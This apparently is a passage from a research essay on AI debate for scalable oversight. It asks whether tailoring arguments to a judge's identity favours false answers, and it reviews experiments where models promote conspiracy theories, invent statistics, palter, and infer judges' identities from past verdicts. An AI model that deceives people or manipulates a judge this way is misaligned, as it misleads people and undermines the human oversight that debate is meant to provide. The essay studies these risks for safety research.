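Carro and colleagues also ran panels of AI judges, instructing some members to hold the true general belief and others the false one. In three-member panels made up only of copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority who had the right answer gave it up 25.8% of the time, compared with 17.7% for those who had the wrong answer. In seven-member panels, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. The judges who were right switched more often even though they had been more confident, so the researchers suggest that wrong positions may be more persuasive in uniform groups.

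The evidence for this is weak. The asymmetry was not significant after correction for multiple tests, and the models may have held more firmly to a falsehood they were instructed to believe. Conformity is much better established, since judges in the minority changed their answers about three times as often as judges in the majority.

Panels that mixed five models showed the opposite pattern, with wrong minority judges giving way more often than right ones. The difference from uniform panels was significant for seven judges but not for three. The mixed panels also varied the judges' personas, so it isn't clear whether the models or the personas caused the difference.

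### Can a model stand in for a believer?

AI judges are cheap, so researchers would like to use them in place of people with strong views. But models usually answer correctly even before a debate. Without an assigned belief, Claude Sonnet 4 was right 85.3% of the time before a debate and 78.9% after it, while GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. To create judges who started out wrong, Carro and colleagues wrote a description of the false general belief into the models' instructions.

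| Judge with the false general belief | Accuracy before debate | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.5% | 20.2% |
| GPT-4o | 17.7% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6.1% | 7.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13.1% | 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 16.7% | 5.6% |
| People, three groups combined | 28.0% | 44.1% |

The models started out more wrong than people who really held the belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro then improved about as much as people did, but the other models improved less or got worse. The models were instructed to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave them good reason. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that the results may partly reflect how each model handled these competing demands. A model that did not change its answer may have been following the instruction to keep its assigned view rather than resisting the evidence.

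Small models were swayed by the order of the arguments. Gemma-3-4B, instructed to hold the true belief, was right 94.8% of the time when the true side's argument appeared first and 29.3% when it appeared second. For such a judge, the order matters more than anything the debaters might learn about its beliefs.

Models without a persona may also lack the bias that makes the haulier difficult to persuade. *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs* (2026) used ten models to repeat four studies of political reasoning, and found that the models didn't appear to reason towards preferred conclusions as people do.

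Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o the profiles of their human judges, including age, politics, religion and answers to 13 questions about Covid-19. These persona judges were right after 78.5% of debates when the debaters knew the profile. GPT-4o without a persona was right after 69.8%, and the human judges after 70.1%. The researchers see this as a sign that persona judges could help supervise advanced AI.

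The high score makes the persona judges less convincing as substitutes for believers, because a persona that reproduced a person's biases should also reproduce that person's mistakes. After debates, GPT-4o agreed with the human judge's verdict 67.9% of the time without a persona and 66.1% with one. For sceptical judges, the persona lowered agreement from 70.4% to 64.8%.

Accuracy alone would produce much of this agreement. Two judges who are right 70% and 78% of the time, and whose mistakes are unrelated, would agree about 61% of the time. The equivalent figure for the judge without a persona is 58%. Actual agreement was about 5 points above the expected figure for the persona judge and about 10 points above it for the judge without a persona, so the persona seems to have made GPT-4o's mistakes less like the person's.

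Stricter instructions about evidence, rather than the persona, may explain the higher accuracy. The persona judges also had instructions to treat evidence as verified only if it came with a source link, and to challenge claims that lacked one. The plain judge had looser instructions about sources.

In the Covid experiment, debaters facing human judges received no information about them, and neither did debaters in the experiments by Carro and colleagues. Only the persona test let debaters tailor their arguments to the judge. When both debaters received the judge's profile and were told to use it to their advantage, the judge was right 78.5% of the time, compared with 77.3% when neither had it. If each figure rests on about 450 debates, as the human results do, chance could easily produce a difference of 1.2 points. Tailoring could also have helped both debaters, with the gains cancelling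 out.

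## Which side has gained more from tailoring in experiments?

No experiment covered here has measured whether tailoring helps the false side more than the true side when the truth clashes with a judge's identity. One that comes fairly close gave rhetorical devices to either side of a debate with a known answer. The two sides seem to have gained about equally, though the estimate is very rough. In another experiment, language models promoted conspiracy theories about as well as they debunked them, on average, as long as they were free to lie. Both experiments used people with no strong stake in the answer, so the results may not apply to the haulier.

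### Rhetoric in the detective debates

Liu and colleagues found the 8.6-point shift in debates about four short mysteries. Each debater stated some facts, made an argument and gave a rebuttal. The judges read the debate but not the story, and earned a 50-cent bonus for picking the side that accused the culprit.

For each story, a model wrote one ordinary debate and 16 variants. In each variant, it rewrote one side's argument and rebuttal to use a single device. The rest of the debate, including the opponent's speeches, stayed the same, so the opponent never responded to the device. A live opponent might have reduced the effect by translating the jargon or pointing out the fallacy.

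| Device | What the rewritten side did | Shift towards that side, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Kept tying its later arguments to facts from its opening | 9.2 (−2.4 to 20.4) |
| Fallacy | Relied on one faulty pattern of reasoning, such as a false dilemma | 7.1 (−3.9 to 18.0) |
| Jargon | Used technical or legal-sounding language | 7.2 (−3.9 to 17.8) |
| Length | Added words and one more supporting reason | 11.1 (−0.8 to 22.3) |

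All four estimates are in the same direction, but only the pooled result is statistically significant. The experiment doesn't show that one device works better than another.

In one story, a guest's pointed heels leave marks in a carpet near a missing necklace. The innocent suspect is a colonel in a baggy suit with large pockets. One judge read a version in which the side accusing the colonel gave longer speeches. The judge found that side more persuasive because the pockets gave the colonel "a better opportunity than the indentations in the carpet", and wrongly picked the colonel.

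Few judges detected the devices. About 55% reported biased arguing in the rewritten debates, but 49% also reported it in the ordinary ones. Only 30% correctly named the side that had used a device. These judges chose that side less often than the other judges did (48% against 63%), but they were no better at finding the culprit (52% against 51%). Discounting a side for its rhetoric helps only if that side is wrong. Judges were asked about bias after giving their verdict, so some may have called a side biased because they had already rejected it.

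### Did the true or the false side gain more?

Liu and colleagues do not report separate results for devices on the true and false sides, but their published figures make it possible to work them out approximately. Of the 297 judges who read a rewritten debate, 174 chose the rewritten side and 153 chose the side accusing the culprit. Let f be the number of judges for whom the rewritten side was the false one. Suppose that y of them chose it, and that x judges chose the rewritten side when it was the true one. Then

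x + y = 174

x + (f − y) = 153

Each side had devices equally often by design, so f should be close to half of 297. If f is 149, x is 89 and y is 85. The percentages barely change if f is a few judges higher or lower.

| Side | Chosen in ordinary debates | Chosen when it used a device | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| True side | 51.4% (37 of 72) | 60.1% (89 of 148) | 8.7 points |
| False side | 48.6% (35 of 72) | 57.0% (85 of 149) | 8.4 points |

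The two gains are almost identical, but that is partly luck. Their difference has a 95% margin of error of about 26 points, so either side could have gained far more than the other. Most of this uncertainty comes from the ordinary debates, which had only 72 judges and whose result counts twice in the difference. The average gain of 8.6 points doesn't depend on those debates, because it is half the gap between the results with the device on one side and with it on the other.

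The mix of stories matters too. Of the 72 judges, 32 read the two stories in which the true side spoke first, and 75% of them were right. The other 40 read the two in which it spoke second, and 32.5% were right. If the two pairs of stories counted equally, as they roughly do among the rewritten debates, the true side would have started at 53.8%. Its gain would then be about 6 points and the false side's about 11. This small correction turns a tie into an apparent advantage for the false side, but that advantage is far too uncertain to rely on.

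Liu and colleagues attribute the difference between these pairs of stories to speaking order. Across all their debates, judges were right 63% of the time when the true side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed order, so judges may have done better on the two in which the true side spoke first because those stories were easier.

The published results for the six AI judges are easier to separate by side. These judges chose the true side in 54% of their verdicts on ordinary debates, 78% when the true side used a device, and 28% when the false side did. The true side gained about 24 points and the false side about 27. But the researchers had used these same judges to select the rewrites, which guaranteed a gain for both sides, so the AI results add little evidence about which side benefits more. The AI judges were also a poor guide to the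 size of the effect on people, which was only about a third as large.

None of the rhetorical devices depended on who the judge was, and the judges had no reason to prefer one culprit to another. At best, the experiment suggests that general rhetoric works for both true and false claims.

### Arguing people into and out of conspiracy theories

Research on conspiracy theories began by testing arguments for the true side. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand showed that conversations in which a model answers a believer's own reasons can durably reduce belief in a conspiracy theory. These conversations are tailored because two people may believe the same theory for different reasons. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied theories that are still developing. Such studies show that a model can help people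 give up a false belief, but not whether it could instill one just as easily.

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. A model then argued for or against the theory, and the participant rated their belief again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so a model arguing for a theory was nearly always arguing for a falsehood.

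The table gives the average movement towards the model's assigned side and, when the model promoted a theory, the share of its checkable claims that were false.

| Model | Promoting the theory | Debunking it | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| Standard GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to argue accurately | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
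| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

In the first two experiments, GPT-4o could lie, and neither promotion nor debunking had a significant advantage. On average, weighting the experiments by their precision, promotion moved people 0.3 points further than debunking, with an interval of about −1.5 to 2.2. That rules out a large average advantage for either side, at least with GPT-4o and undecided people.

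The newer models differed more. Claude moved people about 6 points further when it promoted a theory than when it debunked one, while Gemini moved them about 9 points further when it debunked one. A smaller share of Claude's claims were false than of Gemini's or Grok's. Gemini and Grok might have promoted theories better if they had invented less, but the three models differ in too many other ways to show this. Gemini also failed to argue for the theory in about 12% of the conversations where it was supposed to, which lowers its average. The fourth model, GPT-5.2, usually argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points.

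The conversations don't measure the gain from tailoring, because the model could adapt to what the participant wrote in every one of them, and nobody read a general argument for comparison. Suppose a general argument would have moved people 10 points towards the truth but only 6 towards the falsehood. If one conversation moved people 12 points towards the truth and another moved them 12 points towards the falsehood, the two would look equally persuasive, even though tailoring had added 2 points for the truth and 6 for the falsehood.

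*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025) also separates truthful from deceptive persuasion, but compares models with people who were paid to persuade. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could beat the human persuaders. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 did not beat them at truthful persuasion but was at least as effective as Claude at deceptive persuasion. These results show where models have an edge over people, so they don't settle whether knowing the reader helps deceptive persuasion more than truthful persuasion.

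### When the persuader has to be accurate

Costello and colleagues' third experiment is the most useful for designing a debate because it limits what the false side can do. The researchers told GPT-4o to use accurate arguments both when debunking false claims and when promoting them. Debunking remained about as effective as before, but promotion lost roughly two-thirds of its effect.

Some of that loss came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which GPT-4o was supposed to promote a theory but didn't, often arguing against it while setting out the facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. A debater with an assigned answer has to defend it, so the fairer comparison uses only conversations in which the model followed its instructions. In those, promoting a theory moved people about 3 points less than debunking one (interval 0.1 to 6.1).

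The model could still mislead people without inventing much. Among conversations where the model promoted a belief, the quarter with the most accurate claims raised belief by 5.1 points under the accuracy rule and by more than 10 in the earlier experiments. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, or using true statements to create a false impression. The false side does this in the haulier's debate when it talks about inhalers and leaves out the next town. A rule against inventing claims would remove only part of the false side's advantage.

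### Inventing evidence to suit the reader

Inventing evidence might also make tailoring more effective. If a judge trusts doctors, an honest debater has to find a real doctor who supports the answer, but a dishonest debater can make one up. *Tailored Truths* (Timm, Talele and Haimes, 2025) tested this combination of tailoring and invention with GPT-4o mini. Each of the 33 participants argued for their own opinion in four short debates with the model and read two written arguments. The topics included whether internet access is a basic human right and whether space tourism needs limits.

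In the first kind of debate, the model received no special instructions. In the second, it received the participant's age, gender, profession, education, country and personality scores. In the third, it could make up statistics and sources. The fourth combined the second and third. One copy of the model suggested how to appeal to the participant, another produced statistics to match, and a third wrote the reply. For a teacher with a master's degree, the first copy predicted that she would fear censorship, and the second supplied a survey showing that moderation leads to healthier discussion.

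On a seven-point scale, the ordinary debates moved opinions by 0.78 points and those with invented statistics by 0.82. Using personal data alone reduced the movement to 0.48, but combining it with invented statistics raised it to 1.15. Timm and colleagues think the invented statistics often didn't address what mattered to the participant. In one debate, the model's reply to a supporter of climate regulation was about how much reporting would cost companies. With personal data alone, much of the model's reply expressed sympathy and restated the participant's opinion.

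If the effects of personal data and invention added up, the combination should have moved opinions by about 0.52 points (0.82 + 0.48 − 0.78). It moved them 0.63 points more than that, which would be important because only a dishonest debater could exploit the extra effect. But the margin of error on the 0.63 is about 0.9 points if we treat the four averages as independent. The combined debates also had three copies of the model planning together, which might have improved the replies even without personal data or false statistics.

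The topics had no known answers either, so Timm and colleagues could not compare a true side with a false one. To do that, a researcher would have to give the true side the same personal data and three-part planning, but let it use only real evidence.

Wei and colleagues cite a larger experiment on deceptive arguments, *Can LLMs Persuade Humans with Deception?* by Yeo, Jin and colleagues (2026). As Wei and colleagues summarize it, how well a deceptive argument worked depended on how it related to the reader's existing stance, and on the reader's knowledge of the topic and involvement in it, so it is risky to apply an average from neutral readers to the haulier. But the effect of stance could mean either that deception works best on people who already agree, which would be amplification, or that it works best on people who disagree, because they have further to move.

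The table shows how close each experiment comes to comparing the two sides' gains from tailoring. It includes the persona test by Rahman and colleagues, in which both debaters could see the AI judge's profile.

| Experiment | Compares true and false sides? | Compares tailored and general arguments? | Estimates the difference in gains? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Yes | No, the devices were the same for every judge | Only for general rhetoric, to within about 26 points |
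| Costello and colleagues | Yes | No, every conversation could adapt to the participant | No |
| *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* | Yes | No, it compares models with people | No |
| Timm and colleagues | No, the topics had no known answers | Yes | No |
| Rahman and colleagues, AI judges with personas | Yes | Yes, but both sides tailored together | Only the net effect, and only on an AI judge |

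### Does either side have the advantage?

The case for a false-side advantage rests mostly on the false side's freedom to invent whatever evidence suits the judge. In the conspiracy experiments, requiring accuracy reduced GPT-4o's persuasive effect by about 7 points when it promoted theories and only 2 when it debunked them. But even with full permission to lie, GPT-4o promoted theories only as persuasively as it debunked them. Invention seems to make up for having a weaker case, and nobody has shown that it gains more when the liar knows the audience.

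There is also some evidence that arguments for false claims make a better impression. Participants in the first conspiracy experiment rated the promoting model's arguments as stronger than the debunking model's (4.11 against 3.84 out of 5) and found that model less adversarial, but it did not change their beliefs more. Costello and colleagues suggest that participants gave these ratings because they had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the promoting model agreed with them while the debunking model challenged them. The false side is in a similar position in a clash case.

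The claim that the true side has an advantage has more direct support. In the consultancies run by Rahman and colleagues, advisers who contradicted the judge succeeded more often when they were right, by about 15 points after adjustment. Under the accuracy rule, debunking was more persuasive than promotion even when the model followed its instructions. But these are advantages in persuasion, and the true side may have them without tailoring. If the true side already persuades mainly through good evidence, tailoring may help it less than it helps a side with little else to offer.

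Debunking also produced more large changes of mind. In the first conspiracy experiment, 16% of people moved at least 40 points when the model debunked their theory, compared with 7% when it promoted it. The scale explains part of this difference, though probably not all of it. People started at 55 on average, so many could not have risen by 40 points. If their starting points followed a bell curve with the published spread, about 91% could have fallen by 40 points but only about 67% could have risen by that much.

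The biggest advantage for the truth appeared when participants wrote social media posts about their theory. After debunking, the share who would publicly post in support of it fell by 24 points. After promotion by Claude or Grok, it rose by only about 9 points, and neither rise was statistically significant. Costello and colleagues suggest that people are careful about sharing something false because it could hurt their reputation. But the haulier risks embarrassment at his trade association if he gives the true answer, that the rule worked, so a judge who has to announce his verdict to his own group might favour the false answer more than one who votes in private.

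The evidence appears to favor the view that neither side gained more, but the experiments left out the judge's personal stake, which should create a difference. GPT-4o promoted and debunked theories about equally well, and rhetorical devices seem to have helped both sides of the detective debates. In the earlier model, the false side gains more in a clash case if a > rc, where c is the pull of the judge's identity. A judge with no stake has little loyalty for one side to amplify and little threat for the other to reduce, so both sides should gain almost nothing from tailoring to identity.

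Costello and colleagues checked whether politics affected how much people changed their minds, and found no reliable link with party, conservatism or religiosity. Trust in AI mattered more. But participants had picked theories they were unsure about, which probably excluded the ones their politics had led them to accept or reject. A conservative and a liberal may be equally easy to persuade about the different theories each is unsure of, even if both would resist persuasion on a subject their friends care about.

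The false side seems unlikely to have a large average advantage with neutral people. There are theoretical reasons to expect one with people like the haulier, but the experiments neither confirm it nor rule it out.

### The missing experiment

An experiment to settle the question would need judges with real commitments and factual questions with known answers. Researchers could survey the judges about their groups and values some weeks in advance, so that the survey doesn't put them on their guard. They would then choose questions whose true answer one group would welcome and another would not. If hauliers and clean-air campaigners both judged a debate on whether the exhaust rule worked, it would be a clash case for one group and a congenial case for the other. Differences in how hard the questions are would then affect both groups alike.

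The simplest version of the experiment compares debates in which both debaters receive the judge's profile and tailor their arguments with debates in which neither does. Both conditions should use the same models, word limits and evidence. The untailored arguments must be as good as the researchers can make them, since weak ones would exaggerate the benefit of tailoring.

The debaters should write new speeches for each debate, so that each can respond to the other's tailoring. Researchers should keep debates even when the tailoring failed to sway a test judge. They would also need dozens of questions instead of four stories, or one unusually easy question could decide the result. Banning invented facts in some debates and allowing them in others would show how much of any advantage for the false side comes from lying.

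People could play the debaters. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* called in 2019 for experiments of this kind, which study questions motivated by machine learning without using a machine learning system. Human debaters would be slower than models and would probably need training in how to tailor, since people seldom reframe arguments unprompted. Today's models can write hundreds of tailored speeches cheaply, so recruiting enough judges is harder than producing the speeches.

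### How many judges would it take?

Suppose researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a change of 5 percentage points in how often judges pick the true answer, using the usual 5% threshold for significance. The number of independent judgements needed in each condition is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × V / 0.05²

The first term is about 7.85. V is the variance of the comparison when each condition has a single judgement. For a yes-or-no verdict near 50%, one judgement has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Comparing two conditions adds two of these, so V is 0.5 and

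n = 7.85 × 0.5 / 0.0025 ≈ 1,570

The two conditions together need about 3,140 judgements, all in clash cases. This design measures the net effect when both sides tailor, which is what a developer running debates most needs to know.

Measuring each side's gain separately takes many more. Let p₀ be the chance that the judge picks the truth when neither side tailors, p₁ the chance when only the true side does, and p₂ the chance when only the false side does. The true side's gain is p₁ − p₀ and the false side's is p₀ − p₂. The false side's extra gain is therefore

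(p₀ − p₂) − (p₁ − p₀) = 2p₀ − p₁ − p₂

The starting point counts twice, as it did in the detective debates, and doubling a number quadruples its variance. V is now 4 × 0.25 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5, and

n = 7.85 × 1.5 / 0.0025 ≈ 4,700

Three conditions of this size need about 14,100 judgements. Putting twice as many judges in the condition without tailoring as in each of the others would reduce the total to about 12,600, which is still four times the size of the simpler experiment. If the two sides' gains add together, both designs estimate the same quantity. If one side's tailoring weakens the other's, only the simpler design measures the effect when both debaters tailor.

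The number of judgements an experiment needs depends heavily on the size of the effect. In the earlier illustration, tailoring by both sides lowered the truth's chance of winning a clash case from 55% to 48%, a drop of 7.5 points before rounding. Detecting a drop of that size would require about 700 judgements in each condition, while detecting a net change of 1 point would require about 39,000. The largest test of personalisation found an effect of less than half a point on a 100-point opinion scale, so researchers can't assume that the change in verdicts will be large.

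Adding congenial cases would show whether identity is responsible. If tailoring moved verdicts 5 points towards the false answer in clash cases and 5 points towards the true answer in congenial ones, the difference would be 10 points. Detecting it would take about 785 judgements in each of the four combinations of case and tailoring, again about 3,140 in total. Only half of these would be in clash cases, so the experiment would be less likely to detect the 5-point drop in those cases alone.

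Judgements from the same person are not fully independent, because someone who trusts one debate may trust the next. If each judge decided ten debates and any two of a judge's verdicts had a correlation of 0.1, researchers would need 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many judgements. The simpler experiment would then need about 3,000 judgements in each condition, but only about 300 people to make them. Recruiting 600 people with strong commitments is feasible. The persona test by Rahman and colleagues had perhaps 450 debates in each condition, enough to reliably detect a change of about 8 points but not one of 5.

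## Can an opponent or a procedure cancel a tailored argument?

Developers could try to limit tailoring without knowing exactly how much harm it does. They could rely on the opponent to answer it, warn the judge about it, hide the judge's profile from the debaters, reduce the arguments to their evidence, or use several judges. The evidence on these remedies is limited, and much of it comes from political messages rather than debates about facts. Most of the remedies also weaken both threat reduction and amplification, so they help the true side in a clash case only if amplification was the stronger of the two. Even a remedy that cancelled all tailoring would leave the judge's existing loyalties in place.

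### Answering with a rival frame

Debate already includes one remedy, the opponent's reply. Political scientists have studied this by giving people two opposing frames for the same issue. Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, asked people whether an extremist group should be free to hold a public rally. Some heard a reminder of the importance of free speech, some heard one about the risk of violence, and some heard both. Each reminder alone moved opinion in its direction. People who heard both tended to choose the position that fitted their general political principles.

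That is a good result on a policy question, because people's principles should guide their answer. It is less reassuring on a question of fact. If rival frames return the haulier to his own principles, he is still left with his distrust of regulation. In the earlier log-odds example, cancelling both sides' tailoring would only raise the true answer's chance from 48% back to 55%.

Chong and Druckman (2007), in *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies*, tested when opposing frames cancel out. They had a separate group of people rate how persuasive frames were, then gave participants different combinations of strong and weak ones. On a proposal to limit urban growth, for example, protecting open space was a strong frame in favour and economic cost was a strong frame against. Two strong frames on opposite sides roughly cancelled out. A strong frame beat a weak one, even when participants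 saw the weak one more often. Sometimes a weak frame backfired, leaving people closer to the strong opposing frame than if they had never read the weak one.

A "strong" frame here is only one that people find persuasive, so the false side can have the stronger one. A frame's strength also depends on the audience. The true side's remark about breathing another man's exhaust may impress most people but not the haulier, who has heard it from campaigners for years. If the true side can't find a frame that is strong for this judge, it may do better to leave the false side's frame unanswered and use its words on the next town's admissions.

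Competition seems to limit the effects of framing. Amsalem and Zoizner (2020), in *Real, but Limited*, combined 138 experiments on political framing. On average, frames had medium-sized effects on attitudes, but the effects were small in the more realistic experiments where frames competed. Debates always involve competition, so the small effects are the better guide.

Strong loyalties may change how people respond to either frame. *Framing Effects*, an online research summary, describes an experiment by Bechtel and colleagues during a heated Swiss referendum on immigration. Voters responded to frames and party cues by relying on their existing party attachments, whichever side the frames favoured. A frame that the true side meant to reassure the haulier might likewise remind him which camp he belongs to.

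A reply also does nothing if the judge has already ended the debate. Michael and colleagues found that a central reason for judges' mistakes was ending the debate too early, sometimes right after changing their minds. They suggest making judges wait at least one more round after the opening round or after a swing in their judgement. This takes little extra effort and would give the opponent a chance to answer an appeal that has just persuaded the judge.

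### Pointing out the frame

The opponent can also point out the frame to the judge. Against the speech about the payroll, the true side might say, "My opponent has turned this into a contest between officials and working people. The question is how many people went to hospital in two towns." A rival frame has to be about as strong as the original to offset it. Pointing out the frame is meant to weaken its influence, and the true side can do that without finding a value that the haulier shares.

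The false side can use the same method against threat reduction. It might say, "He praises you for asking questions because he wants you to sign up to the council's answer." That could do more damage than the true side's complaint about the payroll. The haulier may know that a speech is aimed at hauliers and still agree with it, but reassurance probably works only if he thinks the speaker means it. Kahan and colleagues gave a similar warning about spokespeople who the audience suspects were chosen for effect.

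Noticing an appeal also doesn't guarantee the right verdict. In the detective debates, judges who correctly identified the side using a rhetorical device trusted that side less but found the culprit no more often.

### Warning the judge

A developer could give the warning, so that the judge doesn't have to hear it from an interested party. Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, tested such a warning with microtargeted political advertisements, which use data about individuals to fit messages to them.

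The researchers drew on 1,552 political advertisements that had appeared on Facebook in the United Kingdom. A language model rated how much the text of each would appeal to people high or low in the personality trait openness to experience. Participants had scored in the top or bottom 30% on that trait. Each saw ten advertisements that matched their personality and five that didn't. A warning covered five of the matching ones until the participant closed it. In the last two studies, the warning read, in part, "This advertisement appears to be written in a style tailored to appeal to you." Participants rated how persuasive each advertisement was on a five-point scale.

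| Difference in rated persuasiveness, in points | Study 1 (666 people) | Study 2a (432 people) | Study 2b (669 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advantage of matching advertisements without a warning over mismatched ones | 0.215 (0.061 to 0.369) | 0.149 (0.011 to 0.287) | 0.171 (0.014 to 0.328) |
| Reduction when a matching advertisement carried a warning | 0.026 (−0.044 to 0.097) | 0.033 (−0.039 to 0.106) | 0.063 (0.001 to 0.126) |

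The warning reduced persuasiveness slightly in all three studies, but only the last reduction was statistically significant, and barely so. Carrella and colleagues treated any effect smaller than 0.126 points as practically zero, and by that standard the warning had practically no effect. That threshold is high, though, because 0.126 points is most of the advantage that matching gave. When the three studies are averaged by their precision, matching gave an advantage of about 0.18 points, and the warning seems to have removed about 0.04 points of it, or roughly a quarter.

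The design may hide some of the effect of knowing about microtargeting. In the last two studies, everyone read an explanation of it before seeing any advertisements. They also knew that only some targeted advertisements would carry the warning, so they had reason to be wary of the others. The comparison therefore measures what the warning adds for people who already know about microtargeting. A pilot study with separate groups found no significant effect, but it had only about a 25% chance of detecting the smallest effect the researchers cared about.

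Participants also knew that their personality scores came from surveys they had filled in themselves. People mind targeting more when someone has inferred or collected the information without their knowledge. The Intercept describes a Harvard experiment in which people saw identical advertisements with different explanations of why they were seeing them. The advertisements were less effective when the explanation revealed a practice people find unacceptable, such as tracking them on other websites. A judge who learned that a debater had worked out his politics from his questions might react more strongly than Carrella and colleagues' participants did. But some of those participants may have taken the warning as a sign that the advertisement would suit them.

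Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues (2021) tried a different kind of preparation in *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising*. Telling people about their own personalities first made them better at recognising advertisements aimed at them. Carrella and colleagues note that the experiment measured detection, not persuasion.

None of these experiments asked people to choose between two answers. In a debate where both sides tailor, a warning would apply to both, since the developer doesn't know which side is telling the truth. If the warning removed a quarter of each side's tailoring, the true answer's chance of winning in the earlier clash case would rise only from 48% to 49%.

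### Hiding the judge from the debaters

A developer could instead withhold the judge's profile from both debaters. This removes the easiest way to tailor an argument, but debaters could still use rhetoric that works on almost anyone, or tailor to what they can guess about the judge.

A debater can anticipate some judges' values from the subject of the debate alone. Someone arguing that an exhaust rule worked can expect some judges to dislike regulation, and can include a sentence in case this judge does. The judge's behaviour gives further clues. In a study of 58,000 volunteers that Scientific American describes, a model predicted people's political affiliation, gender and sexual orientation from an average of 170 Facebook likes each. Carrella and colleagues mention another model that infers personality from the texts people read online. A judge provides much less data than this, but a debater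 may need only a rough idea of which side the judge is on.

Past verdicts can be especially revealing about a judge's identity. Suppose a debater thinks its judge is equally likely to be a haulier or a clean-air campaigner, and the judge has already decided some untailored debates about similar rules that did work. In the earlier example, a haulier would reach the truth 55% of the time, while the campaigner, for whom this is a congenial case, would reach it 86% of the time. A verdict that a rule failed is therefore 0.45 / 0.14, or about 3.2, times as likely to come from a haulier. One such verdict raises the debater's estimate that it is facing a haulier from 50% to 76%, and a second raises it to 91%.

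Hiding the judge properly would therefore mean hiding his earlier verdicts and giving the debaters a different judge each time. It would also mean hiding his current probabilities, which Michael and colleagues let their debaters see. His questions are harder to hide. A clerk or another model could reword them before passing them on, but might lose their point. In training, the reward reveals the verdict anyway, so the developer would have to make sure that a debater couldn't connect the verdict to anything that identifies the judge. If most judges share a loyalty, the debaters can still learn to appeal to it without identifying anyone.

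Hiding the judge's profile from the debaters also prevents the side arguing for the truth from making its case less threatening to the judge's identity. In the log-odds example, hiding the profile is still worthwhile if reducing the threat would remove a quarter of identity's pull, but not if it would remove three-quarters. Rahman and colleagues tested AI judges with personas and found no clear difference between debates with and without a profile.

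Developers might also share some facts about the judge and withhold others. Aina's theory suggests that the side with the unwelcome answer gains most from learning what evidence a listener has already seen. A developer could, for example, tell both debaters that the judge has read a report on inhalers without telling them what he does for a living. Even this could hint at his job, since hauliers and nurses read different reports.

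### Reducing the arguments to evidence

A neutral editor, human or machine, could also remove tailoring by restating both cases in plain wording before the judge reads them, or by cutting them down to claims the judge can check. The table shows this for sentences from the haulier's debate and one new sentence.

| Original sentence | Neutral restatement | What the judge loses |
|---|---|---|
| False side: "Anyone who has met a payroll knows which of the two gets results." | None, because the sentence gives no evidence | An appeal to his loyalty |
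| True side: "Most rules never face a test, and you are right to ask for one. This one did." | "Data from a similar town allow a test of the rule." | Reassurance that a sceptic can accept the answer |
| False side: "The council is marking its own homework." | "The council introduced the rule and also reported its results." | Some of the scorn, but not the reason for doubt |

The last sentence is tailored to a man who distrusts the council, but it also contains the fair point that someone who reports on their own policy has a motive to flatter it. An editor who deleted the sentence as rhetoric would remove a real reason to check the figures, but to restate it plainly, the editor would have to decide how much suspicion to convey. This is harder when the question is whether the town should keep the rule, because a remark about what neighbours owe each other may be the main argument. Restatement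 therefore works best for factual questions.

Losing the moral language may hurt the true side only a little, because practical arguments were about as persuasive as moral ones in the experiments by Kodapanakkal and colleagues. The true side's best evidence in the clash case, the comparison with the next town, also loses nothing when it is restated.

A simpler procedure is to tell the judge to disregard rhetoric. The debate rules in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) include the line, "The judge will ignore speaking style, rhetoric, and presentation." The paper doesn't rely on its AI jury's verdicts, partly because there were no human experts to check them against. Telling judges to ignore rhetoric doesn't ensure that they can, and Zahraei and colleagues' AI judges failed to follow a similar instruction.

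Neutral wording also doesn't fix omissions, such as the false side's silence about the next town. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), debaters supported their answers with quotations from a text that the judge hadn't read. Human judges got 12% of debates wrong, compared with 22% of consultancies. Most of the errors in debates occurred because the debater with the correct answer performed poorly, usually by choosing poor quotations. Judges who misread the debate or missed key evidence contributed to 25% of the errors. Evidence that the judge can check is valuable, but someone still has to find the right piece and get the judge to notice it.

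Requiring debaters to reply to each other's arguments can help with omission. The same rules in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* require each debater to address every major opposing argument and count a dropped argument as conceded. Once the true side had mentioned the next town, the false side could not talk only about inhalers without conceding that point. It could still say that the two hospitals count admissions differently, and the judge would need some way to check that claim.

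Researchers could also use restatement to test where the false side's advantage comes from, by showing hauliers the same tailored debates in their original wording and in neutral wording. If the advantage disappeared in the neutral version, it came from the frame. If it remained, it came from the choice of facts or the judge's own loyalties.

### Using several judges

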